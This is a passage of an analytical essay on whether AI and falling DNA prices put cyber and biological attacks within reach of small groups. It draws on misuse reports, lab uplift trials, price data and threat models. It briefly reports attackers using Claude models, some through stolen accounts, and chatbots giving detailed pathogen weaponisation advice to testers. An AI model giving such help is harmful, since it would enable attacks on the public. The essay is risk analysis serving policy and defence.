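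Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table includes four of them, along with two of the earlier cases.

| Case | Who was involved | Main change that AI seems to have made |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | One criminal with basic coding skills | A new ability |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | A suspected state-sponsored group | Less human work |
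| Espionage against Ukraine and others, 2026 | A group linked to the Russian state | Faster work on more than 20 targets |
| Attacks on about 50 organisations, 2026 | A Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | Research that continued around the clock |
| Data theft and extortion, 2026 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established criminal group | Faster theft, in some cases within hours |
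| Attacks on political parties and media, 2026 | One French-speaking activist | A smaller team |

The undergraduates had more relevant experience than ordinary beginners, since they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The lone activist is a better example of a small actor doing serious damage. This person attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. Anthropic presents this as AI raising a low-level activist to the standard of an advanced group, but someone who can direct such a campaign for a month may have started with considerable skill.

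Anthropic claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and that a year earlier the campaigns in its report would have needed many skilled operators. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the claim in its headline. The cases are better evidence that attacks need fewer people than that they need less skill. As with drones, fewer people can now do what once took a large organisation, and small teams are easier to keep secret. But Anthropic did not compare these attackers with similar ones who lacked AI, and it says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones.

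Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. The attackers used weaker Claude models. Some did so through access stolen from paying customers, so the price or a ban on their own accounts would not necessarily stop them.

### Are there more attackers and more victims?

The closest thing to trend data on attackers comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored each account from 0 to 100 for the risk it posed with AI's help. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, which is consistent with less skilled people doing more dangerous things.

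A rising share doesn't necessarily mean that the number of dangerous attackers has grown. If 33 of 100 accounts are medium-risk or higher and the number of low-risk accounts then falls from 67 to 26, the share rises to 56 percent with no increase in riskier accounts. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and because it also counts how much the model contributed, it can rise when models improve even if the attackers cause no more damage.

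Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks. Only 54 of the 832 used it to spread through a network they had already entered, though activity inside victims' networks became more common in the second half of the year. This suggests that attackers are slowly starting to use the abilities that AISI measures, but the data don't include the number of victims.

Crime statistics rarely record whether the attacker used AI. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, a third more than in 2023, while the number of complaints fell slightly. Most of the money was lost to fraud, which often requires no hacking. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell by about a third in the same year, from $1.25 billion to $814 million. Models improved throughout this period, so losses did not simply rise with their capability. These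 figures predate the agents that RAND tested in 2026, so they can serve as a baseline for judging those agents' effect. Even a steep rise would not by itself show that novices were responsible, because experienced gangs working faster could produce the same rise.

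## Have cheaper tools put biological weapons within reach of small groups?

The argument is harder to make for biological weapons than for cyber attacks, because making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as information. Some of the tools for that work have become much cheaper. Rob Carlson, the physicist whose solar forecasts came up earlier, published the first collection of prices for DNA sequencing and synthesis in a 2003 paper, *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies*. Sequencing means reading DNA, and synthesis means building a chosen stretch of it from chemicals.

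Carlson began gathering the data in 2000, mostly by phoning people in the industry. He recalls that one reviewer of his paper was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". Kurzweil later cited his charts, which became known as Carlson curves. Carlson expected amateurs to take up the technology, and argued that open networks of researchers would be the best way to keep track of the amateurs' work.

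### The price of writing DNA

Synthesis matters more than sequencing here, since someone who can only read DNA can't make anything with it. These are some of Carlson's prices, in dollars per base (one letter of the genetic code):

| Year | Synthetic genes | Short strands |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $25 | – |
| 2003 | $4 | $0.15 |
| 2006 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 2009 | $0.39 | $0.08 |
| 2014 | $0.15 | $0.06 |
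| 2017 | $0.02 | $0.05 |

A gene of a thousand bases cost $25,000 in 1999 and $20 in 2017. On average the price halved every 1.75 years, a little slower than transistors. It halved every 1.5 years until 2006, every 2.9 years from then until 2014, and about every year after that. The price of short strands, from which companies once assembled genes, took ten years to halve after 2006.

By 2017, a base in a finished gene cost less than a base in a short strand, even though genes are assembled from short strands. Carlson explains in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), an update on his website synthesis.cc, that companies can now assemble genes from strands made in very small volumes on arrays. Sellers put the price of these strands between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base, though he finds the figures hard to pin down. In terms of the fixed-component model, engineers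 had avoided the expensive part.

Gene prices do not seem to have kept falling at the same rate. Extending the average trend from 2017 gives about $0.0006 per base in 2026. But in January 2026 the manufacturer Elegen announced list prices from $0.07 per base pair, and *Gene synthesis price, from the vendors' own pages* (2026) lists prices between $0.07 and $0.15 from four sellers in August. A base pair contains two bases, so even the lowest of these prices is about sixty times the trend price. The real gap is probably smaller, because large customers may pay much less than the list price and some of today's products are longer or more accurate than those of 2017. Still, public prices do not show the cost halving every year or two.

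Carlson's estimates also conflict with each other. In *On DNA and Transistors* (synthesis.cc, around 2016), he estimated that gene prices were falling by only about 5 percent a year, but his later table shows them falling fivefold between 2014 and 2016.

For sequencing, he tells readers to use figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) instead of his own. His sequencing prices fall a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015 and then stay exactly the same, so they may contain an error. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2025) reproduces the institute's series, which runs from 2001 to 2022, without adjusting for inflation. The institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $10,000 in 2011, $1,200 in late 2015 and $500 in 2022. The cost halved every 14 months on average over the whole period, but only about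 every five years after 2015.

Carlson blamed an earlier pause in the fall of sequencing prices on a lack of competition for Illumina, the dominant maker of sequencing machines (synthesis.cc, 2014). Rivals have since helped bring the price of sequencing a genome down to €100–200, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*.

### Why DNA is not like computer chips

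Carlson warns that DNA prices won't necessarily keep falling, because selling DNA differs from selling chips. Better phones contain more transistors, so as each transistor got cheaper, chip makers could sell far more of them, and their revenue grew. But once a company that uses microbes to make a drug has settled on a design, it needs only one correct copy of the DNA and has no reason to order more, because the microbes copy it as they multiply.

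The market for synthetic DNA has therefore stayed small. Carlson quotes a survey that valued worldwide sales in 2014 at $137 million for genes and $241 million for short strands, when a new chip factory cost around $10 billion. Many synthesis companies sold DNA at a loss, and many went bankrupt or were absorbed by other firms. He thinks prices may sometimes rise, either because the survivors can no longer afford to lose money or because they face less competition. "There is no technological determinism here," he writes. Moore's law depended on an 18-fold increase in research effort, and sales of a few hundred million dollars a year could not pay for a similar increase.

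DNA is also a small part of the cost of most projects. Carlson gives the example of a product that takes $50 million or more to develop. Cutting its DNA bill from $50,000 to $500 saves at most 0.1 percent. A small group's project would cost much less, but as DNA gets cheaper, a larger share of the total goes to a laboratory, equipment and people's time.

### What horsepox showed

The best-known evidence that access has widened is the re-creation of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. The virologists Ryan Noyce and David Evans, of the University of Alberta, and Seth Lederman, of the drug company Tonix, reported the work in 2018. Horsepox is not considered dangerous to people, and scientists believe it no longer circulates in nature. The project reportedly cost about $100,000 and took around six months. Evans told advisers to the World Health Organization that it had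 not required exceptional skill, money or time.

Many individuals could raise $100,000, so money is no longer much of a barrier to this kind of work. The project is weaker evidence that skill is no longer a barrier. Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades and had an established laboratory, and experts are poor judges of how hard their own work would be for someone else. He and his colleagues showed that a few specialists could do the work cheaply, but not how many people without that background could do it.

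People who lack the scientific background can pay others for some of the expertise. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, notes that customers can hire outside laboratories to do parts of a project and that chatbots can help coordinate the work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that basic toolkits cost a few hundred dollars online. However, any supplier might notice a suspicious order, and the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

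### The dispute over deskilling

Biologists and social scientists disagree about whether new tools are "deskilling" biology, letting people do with little training what once took years to learn. In 2014 Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, then at King's College London, listed deskilling among five "myths" about synthetic biology and security. Two others were that cheap mail-order DNA makes dangerous agents easy for terrorists to obtain, and that terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties. They argued that policymakers had mistaken the field's goal of making biology as predictable as engineering for a description of how it already worked. Turning pieces of DNA into a working virus still took experience, and the laboratories that automated their work were rich and had expert staff.

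Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion from the history of state programmes. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) she interviewed scientists who had worked on biological weapons for the Soviet Union and the United States. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over several decades, but she thinks it achieved much less than its size would suggest. Its scientists held much of their knowledge collectively, in teams that had worked together for years, and secrecy kept those teams from learning from one another. When a plant in Kazakhstan took over an anthrax weapon developed at another Soviet plant, its staff had full written instructions but still needed several years and the help of dozens of specialists from older sites.

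This is the same pattern as the Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb, and it is strong evidence that instructions alone were not enough. It is weaker evidence about what a small group needs today, because the Soviet military wanted large stockpiles of weapons that would work reliably in war, while terrorists might settle for something much cruder. The scientists were also working with the tools of the 1970s and 1980s.

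Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is closer to the case that worries people now. It had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, many members with scientific training and a former graduate student in virology to run its biological programme. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but it is not known to have killed anyone with them. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used for vaccines. The cult did kill more than twenty people with nerve gas, a chemical weapon, in attacks in 1994 and 1995.

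Aum's failure shows that money and some scientific training were not enough. But an experienced adviser could have pointed out some of the cult's errors, so a group with good advice might get further. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. If AI models can supply that expertise, those failures will become a poor guide to what small groups can do.

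The deadliest biological attack in the United States, the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, cost very little. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one expert with access to anthrax killed people with a biological weapon, which a rich cult had failed to do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to carry out an attack seldom have deep biological expertise.

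### How long do the skills take to learn?

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory biology is a craft people learn from one another. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take students more than fifty attempts, and she thinks AI can contribute little as long as the hard part is physical.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that she and others use “tacit knowledge” to cover very different skills. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months, but that learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a new way takes years. It also points out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including teenagers,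 enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

They also claim that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, the years it takes to become an expert offer little protection. The dispute is largely about this claim, which is hard to settle in public because the evidence for it would itself be dangerous.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly tested what beginners can do. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions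 switched off. Everyone worked alone, without a teacher, on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |
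| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

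After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 86 percent. People with AI also got further through the procedures even when they did not finish, and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, expresses some confidence that the models of mid-2025 had no large effect. That seems fair for these models and these users, but the results are also consistent with AI making success two or even two and a half times as likely.

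The results without AI partly support both Olvera and her critics. Most people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it normally requires in-person teaching. But over 90 percent of them failed to complete the whole sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches things that written advice does not.

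A group that recruited enough people could succeed even if each person had a low chance of success. Nine of the 153 participants, about 6 percent, completed the core tasks. If twenty such people tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70 percent. But if each person had a 10 percent chance of informing the police, as in the earlier example, the group would have only a 12 percent chance of staying secret.

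The researchers made the trial easier than a real project by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and by not asking anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial was also harder in some ways, because participants could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue beyond eight weeks, all of which a determined group could do.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

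The low completion rate could mean that the beginners lacked manual skill or that the AI models misled them. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which people must choose the right pieces and the right way to join them before doing any work by hand. A good model should be able to make both choices correctly.

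Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. The other 31 had gone wrong before manual skill could matter. The original analysis had suggested that most people failed at the laboratory bench, because 56 had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them completed the task. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). The rate for beginners in general is probably lower than 41 percent, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

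Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a larger uplift is plausible today. But nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the newer models, and earlier studies of practical work had ten participants or fewer. The best available measurement is therefore more than a year old, and RAND's hacking tests show that capabilities can change a lot in less time than that.

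### Tests on a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. They found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

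The models often did better alone than the people using them. The Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult questions about failed experiments. According to Hindustan Times, leading virologists averaged 22 percent on it, novices with AI 28 percent, and the newest models alone 55 to 61 percent. Novices therefore missed some of the help AI could have given them, either because they asked the wrong questions or because they did not trust the right answers. Better interfaces, or agents that need less direction, could narrow this gap even if the underlying models did not improve.

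High test scores had made the question urgent. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. A few months later, people with access to o3 and other leading models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than people without them. A test score is a poor measure of how much a model helps someone who must still turn its answers into a working experiment.

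### People who already have the skills

AI may help experts more than beginners because experts can judge a model's advice and carry it out. In safety tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those using Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the assessors did not judge any plan fully workable. No one seems to have run a laboratory trial with experts, which is a serious gap in the evidence because experts face fewer of the other barriers.

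Specialists who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times in April 2026 that several of the chatbots had given detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the information was already public and did not enable real harm, though they were also strengthening their safeguards. Even when information is public, a model can save a user a great deal of work by gathering it and answering follow-up questions. But experts told the Times that an attack would still require significant expertise.

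Enikos's Greek account of another *New York Times* analysis that September quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who thinks chatbots have so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk. He is more concerned about models trained directly on DNA and other biological data, which scientists have already used to design viruses that do not exist in nature. Because such models extend what the best laboratories can do, and someone must still build and test the designs, they are more likely to help states and skilled researchers first. Anthropic had just announced that it had blocked several attempts, some apparently from state laboratories, to get help with pathogens.

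Forecasters expect the danger to rise less than proportionally with uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. These estimates are opinions, and forecasters in the same exercise overestimated how many novices would complete the tasks. But a smaller rise in risk makes sense if beginners' lack of laboratory skill is only one of several barriers to an attack.

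## Does wider access to dangerous capabilities lead to more harm?

Another barrier to an attack is that very few people want to kill on a large scale. If the number of people able to do it grows tenfold and the share who would try stays the same, the expected number of attempts also grows tenfold. But ten times a tiny number may still be tiny. If n people have the capability and a share q of them would attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is

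1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nq).

The table assumes, purely as an illustration, that q is one in 100,000.

| Capable people | Expected attempts per year | Chance of an attempt within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The rarity of harmful intent is reassuring as long as n is far below 1/q, which is 100,000 here. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, that limit rises to 1,000,000. If the price halves every two years and α is 1.3, as in the earlier example, the number of people able to pay grows tenfold about every five years. At that rate, going from the first row of the table to the third would take about ten years.

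The rarity of past attacks is weak evidence about when this will happen. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) reports that most participants in a Swiss project, from more than 30 life science institutes, thought the risk of misuse was very low. Some pointed out that the tools had been around for years and that the 2001 anthrax letters were the only large-scale case. But with 1,000 capable people, nine decades in ten would pass without an attempt, and we still couldn't infer from that how many attempts 100,000 capable people would make.

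The share q could also change as access widens. It could rise because people who learn from a machine at home lack the colleagues who might notice warning signs during a specialist's years of training. But if a tool becomes popular for ordinary work, q could fall, because most of the new users will have no interest in weapons.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether biological attacks are more likely to come from the many actors with few resources or the few actors with a lot. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) lists six: insight (forming the intent), idea, sequence, biosystem, testing and dispersal. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed across actors according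 to a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the number of steps in the chain matters. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of completing any given step, and ten strong actors each have a 90 percent chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
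| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

If an attack takes six steps, a successful attacker is almost certainly a strong one, even though weak actors are a thousand times more numerous. If it takes only three, the attacker is more likely to be weak. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern in the full model.

A tool that helps with every step is therefore much more dangerous than one that helps with a single step. Doubling a weak actor's chance of success at one of the six steps doubles the overall chance, but doubling it at all six multiplies the overall chance by 64. This is a reason to worry more about a capable AI assistant than about cheap DNA.

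According to *Who Should We Fear More*, when the steps in an attack differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit attackers. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step, establishing that a new organism would spread widely outside the laboratory, is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the other steps. He thinks neither biotechnology nor AI makes this much easier. He concludes that only a large programme could cause a global catastrophe, and that governments should look for such programmes instead of policing huge numbers of ordinary users. His figure is theoretical, not measured, and his argument doesn't rule out smaller attacks.

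Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since written that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes the passage in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### Do attackers use the most lethal means they have?

The Global Terrorism Database, compiled at the University of Maryland, lists about 180,000 attacks between 1970 and 2017. Attackers used explosives or guns as their main weapons in more than four fifths of these attacks, and biological agents in only a few dozen. Most of the attackers could not have obtained a biological weapon, so the figures don't show whether they would have used one.

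Vehicles are a better test because so many people have them. A man driving a truck killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, more than most bombings kill, yet the database lists fewer than 200 vehicle attacks in 48 years. Many terrorists prefer weapons they know, and some want public support that they would lose by committing a massacre.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It holds that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* (2020) notes that some groups, including al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, have had the motive. Vehicle attacks are rare, which suggests that few people are willing to kill dozens of others, even among those who easily could. Nobody knows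 how many people would kill millions, because hardly anyone has had the means.

The number of attacks is also a poor guide to the harm they do. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites estimates that a chemical or biological attack with ten times as many casualties is only about a third as likely. If so, attacks ten times larger would cause about three times as many casualties in total, and the rarest attacks account for most of the expected harm. The paper rightly calls its extrapolation from this pattern to billions of deaths "naive". Casualties include people who survive, as most did in Aum's attack, the paper's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties.

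### Kurzweil's case for defence

Kurzweil accepts Joy's warning but rejects his remedy, relinquishment, which means giving up whole fields of research. In *The Singularity Is Near* and earlier essays, he argues that relinquishment would deprive people of cures, require a totalitarian state to enforce it, and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise. He does accept narrow limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In 2005 he and Joy wrote an article in the *New York Times* criticising the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and calling for a crash programme to develop defences against new viruses.

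Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up is the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, programmers developed antivirus software and other protections, and the damage has been small compared with the benefits of computing. Kurzweil answers the objection that computer viruses don't kill people by saying that this strengthens his case, because fewer people would be willing to release something lethal and society would try much harder to stop it.

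The response to Covid-19 partly supports him. Scientists designed a vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome, and regulators authorised the first ones within a year, far faster than for any earlier vaccine. But by then more than 1.5 million people had died. A software company can send a repair to every customer overnight at almost no cost, and a wiped computer can be restored from a backup, whereas vaccines have to be tested in trials, made in factories and given to people in clinics.

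Openness also helps defenders more in software than in biology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing code favours defenders because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers can fix the ones that people report. Researchers who publish a weakness in the human immune system can't fix it in the same way.

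Even in software, a repair only helps people who install it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited, but two months later WannaCry still spread to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. People do respond strongly to lethal threats, as Kurzweil says, but often only after the harm has begun.

### When does more effort on both sides favour the defender?

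The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study how it changes as both sides invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender independently finds and fixes D. The expected number of zero-days is

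A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. If both sides find the same number of flaws in a system with 100, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender, and if the defender finds them all, the attacker has none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the attacker's advantage rises and falls in a similar way in a model of invasions, where a large enough army can defend every point on a border.

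They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, the defender must be able to defend every point with enough investment, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps at lower levels of investment, and the attacker must need a breakthrough somewhere to succeed overall. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, 4 percent get through. Four missiles get through out of 100 but 40 out of 1,000, so the attacker gains when both sides expand equally.

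AI could help defenders find nearly all the flaws in a program. If both sides use similar tools, they may also find the same flaws, which again favours the defender. But the model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that defenders immediately fix those they find. The outcome also depends on who invests in better tools. If the defender still finds 10 flaws while better tools raise the attacker's total from 10 to 90, the number of zero-days rises from 9 to 81. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations with weak security, which benefit from better tools only if they invest in defence.

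Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Vaccines for particular diseases seem unlikely to meet the second condition, since nobody can prepare one for every possible pathogen. Clean indoor air and good masks come closer to meeting it because they work against many airborne diseases at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

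Pilz and colleagues point out that having stronger AI models than the attackers may not help defenders in fields where performance approaches a ceiling. The outcome then depends on whether the capability is more useful for attack or defence.

### Restrict access or adapt?

The strongest argument for restricting access is that some attacks may have no adequate defence, and a catastrophe can't be undone. In the chain model, one well-protected step can be enough to stop an attack. In the example above, restoring a step that weak actors pass only 10 percent of the time prevents 90 percent of their otherwise successful attacks. Screening DNA orders adds such a step, which a fairly small number of companies can carry out with little inconvenience to most customers. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and only a few developers can train the strongest models, so governments could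 control those too. Nuclear weapons show that a dangerous technology can stay rare for decades.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that wider access is dangerous but opposes nonproliferation as the remedy. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that terrorists need only a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach. To keep it from them indefinitely, governments would have to watch more and more people as the necessary hardware shrank from a data centre to a gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect.

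Toner instead proposes treating the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", a period for building defences. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controls on the spread of AI become less practical as more developers appear, and that they also block beneficial uses. The paper recommends measures to avoid harmful use, defend against it and repair the damage. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough because powerful models can run on private hardware.

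The two sides partly agree. Toner counts DNA screening as a form of adaptation, and she supports delaying the open release of new capabilities. She also admits that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly or if the defences are too hard to build. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do if no good defence can be ready in time. In that case adaptation only postpones the harm, while permanent restriction might require the kind of surveillance Bostrom imagined for a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make.

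### How long is the delay?

The delay depends on how fast the price falls. The table uses rates from earlier sections to show the delay for an attacker with $10,000 and a capability that starts at $10 million. The price has to halve about ten times before the attacker can afford it. The last column shows how much longer the attacker would wait if a control made the capability ten times more expensive.

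| Halving time | Where it applies | Delay | Added by a tenfold cost increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | AI, cheapest model (Emberson and Roodman) | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 16 months | AI, list prices (Zhu) | 13 years | 4.4 years |
| 1.75 years | Synthetic genes, 1999–2017 | 17 years | 5.8 years |
| 6.9 years | Solar panels | 69 years | 23 years |

When the price of a dangerous capability falls faster, people have less time to adapt, so controls on access seem more urgent. But a control that works by raising the price also delays access for less time. In AI, the release of open-weight models can shorten the delay to a few months.

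Even if a dangerous capability takes time to spread, defenders can't use the whole delay to build and install defences, because they first have to recognise the danger. If the capability spreads after seven months and organisations need a year to respond, they will be exposed for at least five months. Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as slower releases, because an early warning lets defenders start sooner.

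### Were defences built in time?

In cyber security, the time to prepare has been short. Only about three months passed between the end of RAND's trial with human participants and its success with an AI agent, and many organisations can't respond that quickly. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the known flaws in their internet-facing devices over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, August 2025) argued that American policy had concentrated on restricting chip exports and urging developers to build safe AI, and had too often neglected using AI for defence.

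Rules about who gets AI models have lagged too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differ widely between developers, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of access based on tests of each model's risk.

In biology, defenders have had more time than some people expected. Toner thought in 2025 that the adaptation period for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, but the laboratory trial that summer found no large effect. Defenders used some of that time to improve the software that screens DNA orders. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had found a weakness in it and had worked with its makers to fix most of the problem before publishing.

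The American government used the time less well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of the rules on DNA screening within 90 days. His administration missed the deadline, though new rules have reportedly followed. In August the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines had been the fastest to arrive in the pandemic. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* reports that the administration's 2026 budget proposal would also have cut $361 million, or about 36 percent, from BARDA, the agency that funds vaccines and treatments for emergencies. The proposal was not a final budget, but these decisions count against Kurzweil's expectation that a lethal threat will bring a strong response before anyone has used it.
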